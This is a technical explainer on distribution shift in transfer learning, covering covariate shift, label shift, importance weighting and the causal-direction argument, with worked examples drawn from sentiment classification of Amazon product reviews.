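# Distribution shift in transfer learning: how mismatches between source and target data bias predictions

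## What transfer assumes: domains, tasks and a sentiment classifier

Transfer learning uses data from one setting, the source, to build a model for another, the target. People usually do this to save money, because labelling takes human work and reusing labelled examples of one kind is cheaper than paying for thousands of another. Pan and Yang point out in *A Survey on Transfer Learning* that most learning methods work well only if the training data and the future data share the same features and the same distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in source and target. Some shifts are harmless, but others bias a model's errors in one direction, so the errors do not average out however many predictions one collects.

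A sentiment classifier takes the text of a review and returns one of two labels, positive or negative. A shop with labelled reviews of kitchen appliances might want to run such a classifier on its DVD reviews, which have no labels.

### A classifier that adds up words

The classifier needs each review as a list of numbers. In *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) used a common method. They kept the 5,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases, and recorded for each review a 1 if the term occurs and a 0 if not. This bag-of-words representation discards word order, except within the two-word phrases.

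A linear classifier then gives every term one weight and adds up the weights of the terms present:

score(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Here xⱼ is the 1 or 0 for term j, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. The classifier labels a review "positive" if its score is above zero. Logistic regression, a widely used version, also turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Training looks for the weights that make the labels of the source reviews most probable, with a penalty on large weights.

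A term that never occurs in the source has xⱼ = 0 in every training review. Its weight doesn't affect the fit, so the penalty sets it to zero. Glorot and colleagues give "malfunctioning", "reliable" and "sturdy" as adjectives typical of kitchen appliance reviews, and "thrilling", "horrific" and "hilarious" as typical of DVD reviews. Suppose training on kitchen reviews yields b = −0.1 and weights of +1.2 for "reliable" and +0.9 for "sturdy". A review reading "reliable, sturdy" scores 2.0, which corresponds to an 88% probability that it is positive. A DVD review reading "thrilling, hilarious" contains only unfamiliar words, so it scores −0.1 and is classified as negative. Every other review made up entirely of unfamiliar words is also classified as negative, even if it praises the film.

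### Domains, tasks and the ways they differ

Pan and Yang split a learning problem into a domain and a task. A domain is a feature space together with a distribution of inputs, P(X). For the reviews, the feature space is the set of all possible lists of zeros and ones, and P(X) is the probability of each list. A task is a set of labels together with P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. Here, that is the probability that a review with given words is positive or negative. They define transfer learning as a method that aims to improve prediction in the target with knowledge from the source when the domains, the tasks or both differ.

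Each definition has two components, which makes four places where source and target can part ways. A further case appears on factoring the joint distribution the other way round:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The right-hand side starts from the class proportions P(Y) and asks how positive and negative reviews are each worded.

| What differs | Name | Example with reviews |
|---|---|---|
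| The feature space | Feature-space mismatch | The source reviews are in English, the target reviews in German |
| P(X), while P(Y\|X) stays the same | Covariate shift | "Hilarious" is rare in kitchen reviews and common in DVD reviews, but is praise in both |
| The set of labels | Different label sets | The source has two labels, the target has five star grades |
| P(Y\|X) | Concept shift | "Very predictable" is praise for an oven and a complaint about a novel |
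| P(Y), while P(X\|Y) stays the same | Label shift | One in twelve source reviews is negative, against more than one in three target reviews |

Different label sets are easy to notice because a classifier with two outputs cannot return five grades. The other mismatches can go unnoticed, even a difference in language. English and German may share enough names and loanwords for an English classifier to return a label for every German review.

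Label shift overlaps with the other rows. If P(X|Y) stays fixed and negative reviews become more common, so do the words used in them, which changes P(X). By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) also changes, because an ambiguous review is more likely to be a complaint when complaints are more common. Pan and Yang accordingly list unbalanced classes as an example of a difference in P(Y|X). The separate name is still useful because label shift changes how often praise and complaint occur but not how they are worded. Concept shift is a change in what the words indicate about the product. Real pairs of domains seldom fit just one row. Moving from reviews of ovens to reviews of novels changes the vocabulary, the meaning of some words and probably the share of complaints.

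### Source error and target error

For a classifier h, the expected error on the source is the total probability, under the source distribution, of the review-label pairs that h gets wrong. The expected error on the target adds up the same mistakes under the target distribution:

R_S(h) = Σ P_S(x, y) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

R_T(h) = Σ P_T(x, y) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

The bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Subtracting gives

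R_T(h) − R_S(h) = Σ [P_T(x, y) − P_S(x, y)] · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

If the two joint distributions are equal, every term is zero and the errors are equal. If they differ, the gap depends on whether the classifier's mistakes fall on review-label pairs that are more probable in the target than in the source. The standard check in machine learning, testing on source examples held back from training, estimates only R_S. In the extreme case, where no review-label pair can occur in both source and target, a classifier with no errors on the source can be wrong about every target review.

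*Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) reports a real case close to that extreme, in spam filtering. The experiment used 4,205 emails and 5,338 text messages, described by 4,272 words that occur in both collections. Despite this shared vocabulary, logistic regression trained on emails misclassified 7.3% of emails and 80.4% of text messages, much worse than random guessing.

A shift can also be harmless. In the same paper, a classifier trained on action-film reviews misclassified 13.6% of family-film reviews, while one trained on family-film reviews misclassified 19.6%. There were 3,402 action-film reviews and only 1,249 family-film reviews, so the larger training set probably outweighed the difference in wording.

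### The Amazon benchmark

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) introduced the standard test for sentiment classifiers under shift in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. They noted that people express sentiment differently in different domains, and that labelling reviews for every domain is impractical. The benchmark has Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews of each and several thousand more without labels. Training on one product type and testing on another gives twelve source-target pairs.

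Pan and Yang reprint the accuracies from 2007. A plain linear classifier, applied to the target domain without adjustment, averaged 74.5% over the twelve pairs, where guessing gets 50%. It did best from electronics to kitchen appliances (84.0%) and from kitchen appliances to electronics (82.7%). The four lowest accuracies, all just under 71% and within 0.3 points of each other, were for electronics to DVDs, electronics to books, books to electronics and kitchen appliances to books. Later repetitions with other linear classifiers gave similar results. Glorot and colleagues measured an average error of 24.3% (75.7% accuracy), and Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, measured an average accuracy of 73.1%.

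Some product types are harder to classify than others even with their own training data, so these figures do not show how much accuracy was lost by moving from source to target. Glorot and colleagues therefore use the transfer loss, which is the error of a classifier trained on the source and tested on the target, minus the error of a plain classifier trained and tested on the target. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* gives both errors for logistic regression, on a larger version of the data with 27,677 reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews misclassified. Where the row and column are the same product, the classifier was trained on the target's own labels.

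| Trained on | Tested on books | Tested on DVDs | Tested on electronics | Tested on kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 14.5 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 18.8 |
| DVDs | 19.0 | 15.3 | 20.2 | 18.2 |
| Electronics | 26.2 | 24.0 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Kitchen | 27.7 | 23.0 | 13.1 | 9.5 |

The average transfer loss is 7.3 points, but hardly any pair is near the average. Books and DVDs form one cluster, and electronics and kitchen appliances form another. Within a cluster, the loss is 1.5 points for three of the four pairs and 4.5 for DVDs to books. Between clusters, it ranges from 7.7 to 13.2 points. The worst pair is kitchen appliances to books, where error nearly doubles, from 14.5% to 27.7%. The loss from books to kitchen appliances is 9.3 points, so a single measure of the distance between two sets of reviews cannot account for the loss in both directions.

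Ziser and Reichart tested the same kind of classifier on a more distant domain, sentences from blogs, and average accuracy fell to 65.2%. The classifier trained on kitchen reviews labelled 61.6% of the blog sentences correctly, compared with 56.4% for labelling every sentence positive.

The benchmark is artificially balanced, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in every product type. P(Y) therefore doesn't differ between product types, and the losses must come from how positive and negative reviews are worded. The wider collection behind it, with 22 product types, is not balanced. Glorot and colleagues counted 8.3% negative reviews for music and 37.8% for software. Their plain classifier had an average transfer error of 14.5% on this larger set, compared with 24.3% on the benchmark, but much of that difference is due to the rarity of negative reviews. By their counts, a rule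 that labels everything positive would be wrong only about 19% of the time, averaged over the product types.

The classifiers date from 2007 to 2016 and weigh single words and short phrases. Their losses don't indicate how much a current language model would lose on the same pairs.

### What "biased" means

Transfer loss measures how many predictions are wrong. Predictions are biased when their errors consistently go in one direction for some class, kind of input or group. (The constant b in a linear classifier is also often called the "bias", which is a separate use of the word.) This bias can take three forms, and a classifier may show one without the others.

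A classifier's errors may mostly go in one direction on a certain kind of input. The kitchen classifier that labels every review full of unfamiliar words negative is biased in this sense. Overall accuracy can hide this bias, as it does in Ziser and Reichart's results. They compared their adaptation method with an earlier one over 24,000 test predictions, half of them on positive reviews, and theirs was about 2 points more accurate. It was about 7 points better on positive reviews but about 3 points worse on negative ones. They connect this to the unlabelled reviews their method learns from, which skew heavily positive, with average ratings between 3.96 and 4.33 stars out of 5, depending on the product.

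The estimated share of positive reviews may also be wrong. This matters because many users of a sentiment classifier care less about any single review than about the overall share, such as whether opinion of a product has improved this month. Suppose a classifier mislabels 20% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. On a balanced set, these errors cancel and it labels half the reviews positive. In the full Amazon collection, about 88% of book reviews are positive, but the classifier would label only about 73% of them positive (0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12). Its accuracy is 80% on both sets, and collecting more reviews would not bring the estimate closer to 88%.

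Finally, error rates may differ between groups of people. Suppose a tenth of reviewers write in a dialect that is rare in the source data, and the classifier misclassifies 30% of their reviews and 10% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 12%, and the difference between the groups can't be seen from that figure alone.

### Which target data are available

The options for handling a shift depend on what target data is available. With labelled target reviews, even a few hundred, researchers can measure target error directly and train on those reviews alone or together with the source. Only with such labels can they observe negative transfer, where using source data gives a worse target model than leaving it out. They test for it by comparing a model trained on both sets with one trained on the target labels alone. The transfer losses on the Amazon benchmark are not evidence of negative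 transfer, because those experiments never added source data to a target training set. It is also not negative transfer when an adaptation method does worse than no adaptation, as structural correspondence learning, a method that links words across domains, did from kitchen appliances to books (66.1% against 70.9%). Pan and Yang call avoiding negative transfer an important open problem, on which they had found little published research.

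More often there are plenty of target reviews but no labels for them. Domain adaptation covers the methods that use such data to make a source-trained model work on the target. Ziser and Reichart call the setting without target labels unsupervised domain adaptation, while Pan and Yang call it transductive transfer learning and keep "unsupervised" for problems with no labels on either side. Unlabelled reviews reveal P(X) in the target, and so which words have become common or rare, but not P(Y|X). Reviews reading "very predictable" look the same whether the reviewers were pleased or bored. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* notes that without target labels, nobody can know whether making the source and target inputs match also brings the relation of labels to inputs closer together. That paper and Ziser and Reichart both also choose the strength of penalties and similar settings by accuracy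 on source reviews, though the best settings for the source may not be the best for the target.

Sometimes the developer has to finalize the classifier before the first target review arrives. The developer then has only the source data, perhaps from several product types, and assumptions about what will stay the same.

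## Covariate shift: the same rule, different inputs

Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). The target contains a different mix of reviews, but the correct label for any given review is the same in both settings. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give an example with photographs. The training images show dogs sitting on grass, and the new image shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, but the correct label is still "dog".

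Under covariate shift, a classifier's error can rise in the target even when the classifier and the rule both stay the same. The reason isn't obvious, since the rule it learned from the source still holds. Suppose a sentiment classifier mislabels 5% of plain reviews, which only praise or only complain, and 30% of mixed reviews, which do both.

| | Plain reviews | Mixed reviews | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
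| Classifier's error | 5% | 30% | |
| Share of the source | 90% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Share of the target | 40% | 60% | 20% |

The error rises from 7.5% to 20% because mixed reviews are more common in the target. Retraining may not reduce it. If identically worded mixed reviews are positive 70% of the time and negative 30%, no classifier that uses only the words can get below 30% error on them, so the target is harder to classify. Covariate shift makes the classifier worse only when training on the source produces a worse rule for the target than training on the target would have.

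A statistical test on unlabelled target reviews can detect the change in P(X), but not a hidden variable that affects the label and is missing from the text. Such a variable would violate the assumption that P(Y|X) is the same in source and target.

### When training on the source is enough

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows when the choice of inputs matters. The paper deals with sample surveys and designed experiments, where the inputs that researchers observe follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. It considers models fitted by maximum likelihood, meaning that training picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(Y|X) exactly, and misspecified otherwise. Shimodaira showed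 that ordinary training, which counts every source example equally, is optimal for a correctly specified model as the sample grows. If the model is misspecified, it is better to weight each example by the ratio of its input's probability in the target to that in the source.

Feng and Tian (2024) give a short proof of the first part in their course slides, *Lecture 3*. If reviews with a given wording are positive 70% of the time, a model that predicts 70% for them has an average log-probability of 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61, while one that predicts 90% averages −0.76. Predicting the true probability gives the best average for every wording, and therefore for any mixture of reviews. P(X) determines how much each wording contributes to the overall average, but the same parameters maximize that average in source and target.

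That argument assumes unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a version for finite samples. With n labelled source examples, the extra loss on the target, beyond what the true rule would incur, is on the order of

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the source and target inputs, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix product. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain each parameter is given the source data, and I_T measures how much the target loss depends on each parameter. Up to a constant factor, no other method does better with the same data.

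The simplest model for the reviews above has two parameters, the probability of a positive label for plain reviews and the probability for mixed ones. For that model the trace is 0.4/0.9 + 0.6/0.1 ≈ 6.4, compared with 2 if source and target had the same mix. The developer would need about 3.2 times as many source labels as target labels for the same precision, but the model would still converge on the right rule.

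*A survey of transfer learning*, by Weiss, Khoshgoftaar and Wang, cites Shimodaira for the broader claim that a learner trained on the source will not perform optimally on a target with different inputs. With large samples, the claim holds only if the model is misspecified.

### A model too simple for the rule

Consider a classifier that sees only single words, applied to reviews that consist of one of four phrases.

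| Review | Correct label | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | positive | 45% | 40% |
| "bad" | negative | 40% | 25% |
| "not good" | negative | 10% | 5% |
| "not bad" | positive | 5% | 30% |

The labels involve no uncertainty and are the same in both domains, but a linear classifier can't get all four phrases right. It needs a negative weight on "not" to tell "good" from "not good" and a positive weight to tell "bad" from "not bad". The rule with the fewest source errors uses a negative weight and gets "not bad" wrong, so its error is 5% in the source and 30% in the target. A rule with a positive weight would get "not good" wrong instead, for an error of 10% in the source but only 5% in the target.

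The source-trained rule's errors are all false negatives. It labels every "not bad" review negative, so it predicts that 40% of target reviews are positive when 70% are. More source reviews of the same kind would not fix this, but giving "not bad" its own weight would. Glorot and colleagues' representation does this for two-word phrases frequent enough to be among its 5,000 terms. With that weight, the model is correctly specified and the same rule works best in both domains.

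### Frequency feature bias and missing overlap

Even a model that could represent the true rule may lack the data to learn it. In text, this usually happens because domains use particular words at different rates. Weiss and colleagues describe a classifier trained on movie reviews and used on book reviews. General words occur at similar rates in both, but subject-specific words are much more common in one than in the other. Weiss and colleagues call this frequency feature bias, and it makes P(X) differ between the domains. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of "useful", which expresses praise more often in kitchen appliance reviews than in book reviews.

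A word that is common in the source but rare in the target does little damage, because the classifier seldom uses its weight. The reverse case is worse. *Effective Approach to Develop a Sentiment Annotator For Legal Domain* (2020), which transfers a classifier from movie reviews to court opinions, uses the term "under represented words" for words that are frequent in the legal texts but rare or absent in the movie reviews.

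Suppose a word occurs in four source reviews, three positive and one negative. The log-odds of a positive label are ln 3 ≈ 1.1, with a standard error of about 1.15, so these reviews are only weak evidence that the word signals praise. With 300 positive and 100 negative reviews, the estimate would be the same but the standard error would be about 0.12. The penalty on large weights also pulls a rare word's weight towards zero. If a fifth of target reviews contain the word, the classifier applies the same weight to all of them, so the random error from four source reviews biases all those predictions in the same direction instead of averaging out.

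At the extreme, the source contains no examples of some target inputs. Overlap is the condition that every input occurring in the target could also occur in the source. The condition is about possible inputs rather than the training sample, because 5,000 terms allow 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ lists of zeros and ones, and few target reviews will exactly match a training review. A correctly specified model can handle some inputs that the source lacks. If it has learned the weights of "reliable" and "overpriced" from separate reviews, it can score a review that contains both. Ge and colleagues' theorem therefore places no limit on the ratio of target to source probabilities. But it requires I_S to be invertible, and a word that never occurs in the source, such as "thrilling" for the kitchen classifier, makes I_S singular.

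### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the target error of a classifier h can be rewritten as an average over the source:

R_T(h) = Σ P_T(x) · P(y|x) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

= Σ P_S(x) · P(y|x) · [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

= Σ P_S(x, y) · w(x) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

The first line assumes that source and target share P(Y|X). The second multiplies and divides by P_S(x), which requires overlap: P_S(x) must be positive wherever P_T(x) is. The ratio w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x) is the importance weight. Multiplying the error on each labelled source review by its weight and averaging the results therefore estimates the target error without any target labels.

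In the example with plain and mixed reviews, a plain review has weight 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and a mixed one 0.6/0.1 = 6. With the expected proportions, 1,000 source reviews include 900 plain reviews with 45 errors and 100 mixed reviews with 30 errors. The weighted count is 45 × (0.4/0.9) + 30 × 6 = 200 errors per 1,000, which matches the target error of 20%.

The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 target labels because it rests mostly on 100 mixed reviews. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

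n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,778, so n_eff ≈ 265. The formula is a rule of thumb, and here it overstates the effective sample size. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 265 labelled target reviews and 1.3 points for 1,000. Its standard error is above 2.5 points because the prediction errors are concentrated among the heavily weighted reviews.

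The ratio n/n_eff equals 1 + Var(w), with the variance taken over the source. For weighted training, *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) quotes a bound on the gap between weighted source error and target error. The bound is proportional to √(1 + Var(w)), about 1.9 in this example, and shrinks with the sample size m roughly as m^(−3/8), slightly more slowly than the m^(−1/2) of the standard bound without a shift.

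Weights can also change which classifier training produces, if training minimizes the weighted sum of the losses instead of the plain sum. In the example with four phrases, "not good" has weight 0.5 and "not bad" has weight 6. Getting "not bad" wrong therefore adds 0.05 × 6 = 30% to the weighted error, while getting "not good" wrong adds 0.10 × 0.5 = 5%, so weighted training on the source picks the rule that is better for the target.

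Shimodaira's result implies that weighting a correctly specified model reduces precision with no long-run benefit. A misspecified model needs the weights, but with a moderate sample the best choice lies between equal and full weights. Shimodaira selects it with a criterion that estimates the expected loss. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one compromise, raising each weight to a power γ between 0 and 1. For the plain and mixed reviews, γ = 0.5 changes the weights to 0.67 and 2.45. The effective sample size rises from 265 to 714, which makes the estimate steadier. But the estimated error, after dividing by the sum of the weights, falls to 12.2%, well below the true 20%.

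### Where the weights come from

In practice nobody knows P_S(x) or P_T(x), so the developer estimates the weights from source reviews and unlabelled target reviews. Estimating each distribution separately and dividing is the obvious approach, but Lemberger and Panico call it risky because a small error in the denominator can produce a huge one in the ratio. For example, estimating a review's source probability as 0.0005 when it is really 0.001 doubles the review's weight. Feng and Tian also point out that if source and target differ in a single feature, the ratio depends on that feature alone, but separate estimates would have to get all the others right too.

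**A domain classifier.** A model trained to tell source inputs from target inputs supplies the ratio directly. The developer pools n_S source reviews with n_T target reviews, ignores the sentiment labels and trains the domain classifier to predict which set each review came from. If p(x) is the true probability that a review in the pool belongs to the target, Bayes' rule gives

p(x) = n_T · P_T(x) / [n_T · P_T(x) + n_S · P_S(x)]

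w(x) = (n_S / n_T) · p(x) / [1 − p(x)]

With 1,000 reviews from each domain, the pool has 900 plain source reviews and 400 plain target reviews, so p = 400/1,300 ≈ 0.31 and w = 0.44. For mixed reviews, p = 600/700 ≈ 0.86 and w = 6. Any classifier that outputs probabilities works, but the probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1, because p = 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and p = 0.99 gives a weight of 99.

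**Kernel mean matching.** This method skips the probabilities and looks for weights that make the source resemble the target on average. In a simple version, it would choose weights such that the weighted share of source reviews containing "hilarious" equals the share in the target, and likewise for every other word. Feng and Tian note that matching a finite set of averages leaves many possible weightings. Kernel mean matching therefore uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are and implicitly defines a much longer, often infinite, list of features Φ(x). It then solves

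minimize ‖ (1/n_S) Σ wᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_T) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

where xᵢ are source inputs and x′ⱼ target inputs, subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B and an average weight within ε of 1. The ceiling B keeps any one review from dominating. For kernels rich enough to tell any two distributions apart, such as the Gaussian kernel, only the true weights achieve a perfect match when the method has the full distributions.

Lemberger and Panico recount a test on 699 tumours, each described by ten whole-number features and labelled benign or malignant. The experimenters created a shift by dropping examples according to their features, then compared a support vector machine trained with and without the estimated weights. The weights reduced error clearly when heavy regularization forced the model to be simple, and moderately when regularization was very light. At levels in between, they sometimes increased error slightly.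 The gain for simple models fits Shimodaira's theory. Lemberger and Panico conclude that the method is worth trying but needs checking each time, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the kernel.

Other methods fit a formula for the weights directly. Least-squares importance fitting, which Lu and colleagues describe, minimizes the average squared difference between the formula and the true ratio. This doesn't require knowing the true ratio, because the calculation needs only averages that can be estimated from the two samples. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) recounts the development of direct estimation and lists telescoping ratio estimation as a remedy for domains that are far apart. This method inserts a series of intermediate distributions between source and target, estimates the ratio for each short step and multiplies the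 results.

**A low-dimensional representation.** All these methods work poorly when inputs have many features. Feng and Tian give an error rate for an estimator that compares how many source and target points fall near x. If the ratio varies smoothly (formally, if it is Lipschitz), the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data in one dimension and about 4,000 times as much in ten, and a bag-of-words representation has thousands of dimensions.

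Many of those dimensions have no bearing on sentiment, and weighting on them makes the error estimate less precise. Suppose half the source reviews and a tenth of the target reviews mention delivery, and that mentioning it is unrelated to the label and to whether a review is plain or mixed. Correcting for this difference multiplies a review's weight by 0.2 if it mentions delivery and by 1.8 if it doesn't. The estimated error is still 20% on average, but the effective sample size of 1,000 reviews falls from 265 to 161. If the label depends on a review only through a short summary z, and the classifier uses only z, then P_T(z)/P_S(z) can replace the full ratio in the derivation.

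*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) builds a method on this idea. The method first learns a representation meant to keep whatever predicts the label, then estimates and applies weights in that smaller space. The representation doesn't need to have the same distribution in source and target, because the weights correct for the remaining difference. In the paper's theoretical model, ignoring a relevant shift biases the result, and weighting an irrelevant one increases the expected loss. A representation that discards something relevant reintroduces the bias, so the paper's bound on target error includes a term for the quality of the representation.

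Errors in estimated weights carry over into the classifier trained with them. Lu and colleagues therefore propose alternating between updating the weights and updating the classifier during training.

### Extreme weights and missing overlap

If one kind of review makes up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target, its weight is 100. A sample of 1,000 source reviews contains one such review on average, and a single mistake on it adds 10 percentage points to the estimated target error. About 37% of such samples contain no reviews of that kind, so the estimate leaves out a tenth of the target without any sign of the omission.

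Overlap alone doesn't prevent this. Lemberger and Panico consider a single feature that follows a normal distribution in each domain. Both distributions cover the entire number line, so they overlap everywhere, but the weights have finite variance only if the source standard deviation is more than 1/√2 (about 71%) of the target standard deviation. With a narrower source, rare inputs in the tails carry such large weights that the effective sample size shrinks toward zero as a fraction of n as n grows.

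*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work avoids the problem by assuming that the ratio has an upper bound or is known exactly. The paper aims to estimate ratios that are finite at every input but have no upper bound, and to use them in weighted training. This does not help with inputs that never occur in the source, where the ratio is infinite. Feng and Tian describe that case as not fixable in general.

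The error from missing overlap can be bounded. If 10% of target reviews are of a kind that the source never contains, and the classifier's error on the other 90% is 20%, the overall target error is between 18% and 28%. Source labels can't narrow that range. The true weights would average 0.9 over the source, and an average below 1 would be a warning of missing overlap. Kernel mean matching hides this warning because it forces the average to stay close to 1, spreading the missing tenth of the weight over reviews that the source does contain. A domain classifier gives a better hint, since it should assign the unfamiliar reviews a probability close to 1 of coming from the target.

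Some measures of distance between distributions remain finite even when the distributions don't overlap. One is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that one set of inputs has to move to match the other. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) use it in *TRACE* to study how replacing a model changes error on the original source. One step bounds the change in a fixed model's loss between the two domains by the Wasserstein distance times the loss's sensitivity to the input, meaning how fast the loss changes as the input moves with its label held fixed. But a classifier that labels every review positive has a sensitivity of zero, so the bound implies that its loss can't change, even though its error rises if the target contains more complaints. A valid bound would also have to account for how quickly P(Y|X) changes from one input to the next.

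### Networks that fit all their training data

Weighted training works by changing which mistakes the model makes. Large neural networks can often fit every training label, which leaves no training mistakes to trade off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same class weights but different random starting points. The effect of weighting also faded when they trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize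 whether two sentences have the same meaning.

The form of the loss may explain this. Once a network labels an example correctly by a margin m, its loss on that example is about e^(−m). A weight of 6 changes the loss to 6e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 1.8)), which has the same effect as reducing the margin by 1.8. A weight of 256 is equivalent to reducing it by about 5.5. Without a penalty on large parameters, training keeps increasing the margins, so these fixed reductions matter less and less. For linear models on separable data, Byrd and Lipton cite a proof that the decision boundary converges to the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the training points lie and not on their weights.

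An L2 penalty discourages large parameters, which keeps the margins finite. In these experiments, it restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton find the L2 penalty unsatisfactory as a remedy because the size of the correction then depends on the penalty's strength, which is unrelated to how much source and target differ.

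They assigned weights by class, as a correction for label shift would, so their experiments are indirect evidence about covariate shift. The argument about margins applies wherever the weights come from, and later theory supports it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally analyzed the fading effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Ge and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Zhai and others that, in linear models with more parameters than data, a broad family of reweighting methods gives the same result as unweighted training once training error reaches zero. Under this theory, weights can still matter if training stops earlier. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their value then depends on how they affect the margin and how well they balance the source and target distributions.

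Ge and colleagues argue that models with enormous numbers of parameters don't need the weights, because they can represent almost any rule and so are approximately correctly specified. But their theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. A network that can fit any set of labels violates both conditions. Many different settings of its parameters fit every source review, and they can give different predictions for a kind of review that is rare in the source and common in the target. Ge and colleagues also cite work on flexible nonparametric models in which unweighted training is provably suboptimal under covariate shift. So even when weighting has no effect on a network, the shift may still bias its predictions.

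Importance weights remain useful for evaluating such a network, because its parameters are fixed during evaluation. If the weights are accurate and overlap holds, the weighted error on held-out source reviews estimates the network's target error, just as it does for a linear classifier. Importance-weighted cross-validation uses the same calculation to choose between models. It can also select the strength of the L2 penalty or when to stop training, settings that influenced the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

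## Label shift: the same classes in different proportions

Label shift changes the class proportions P(Y) but not P(X|Y), the wording typical of each class. If a product gets worse, more of its buyers complain, but satisfied and dissatisfied buyers may each write as they did before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists several other names for label shift, including prior probability shift and target shift.

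### Which conditional distribution stays fixed

Label shift and covariate shift both normally change P(X) and P(Y) together, because the distribution of either variable is an average over the other:

P_T(x) = Σ P(x|y) · P_T(y) under label shift

P_T(y) = Σ P(y|x) · P_T(x) under covariate shift

The difference is which conditional distribution stays the same between source and target. Suppose a classifier's only feature is the word "disappointed", which occurs in 30% of negative and 2% of positive source reviews, and the word is rarer in the target reviews.

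| | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the word | 16% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Positive reviews | 50% | 90% | 56% |
| Negative reviews that contain the word | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Reviews with the word that are negative | 94% | 63% | 94% |

Unlabelled target reviews show only the first row, which fits both assumptions. Label shift implies that 90% of the target reviews are positive, while covariate shift implies that 56% are.

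### The argument from causal direction

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) proposes choosing between the covariate shift and label shift assumptions by asking whether inputs cause labels or labels cause inputs. It assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect, P(effect|cause), contains no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in those frequencies is no reason to expect the mechanism to change. If inputs cause labels, the mechanism is P(Y|X), and a new mix of inputs produces covariate shift. If labels cause inputs, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and a new mix of labels produces label shift.

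Handwriting is an example of labels causing inputs, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, by Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), uses the example of medical diagnosis. During a pneumonia epidemic, P(Y|X), the share of coughing patients who have pneumonia, rises, but pneumonia makes people cough as often as before. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), many classifiers predict a cause from its effects.

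The argument requires that no hidden variable influences both inputs and labels. Lipton and colleagues point out that if one does, neither assumption is exactly true, though label shift may still be a good approximation.

The evidence for the argument is indirect. If cause and mechanism are independent, extra unlabelled inputs should improve a model only when labels cause inputs, because P(X) contains information about P(Y|X) only in that case. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted published regression results by their own judgement of the causal direction. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where they thought the predicted variable was a cause (p = 0.016), but made no significant difference on nine where they thought it was an effect (p = 0.65). *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 100 results on learning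 with unlabelled text and 30 on domain adaptation, and found them consistent with the theory. Neither comparison measured whether P(X|Y) stayed the same across domains.

### Does the opinion cause the review?

Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as a problem where the label causes the input, because the writer's opinion leads to the text. They note that for some tasks the direction depends on how the data were collected. In their example, the intent behind a message causes the text if the writer states it before writing, but the text causes the label if other people read the message and annotate it. By the same reasoning, star ratings from the reviewers themselves point towards label shift, while labels from hired readers point towards covariate shift.

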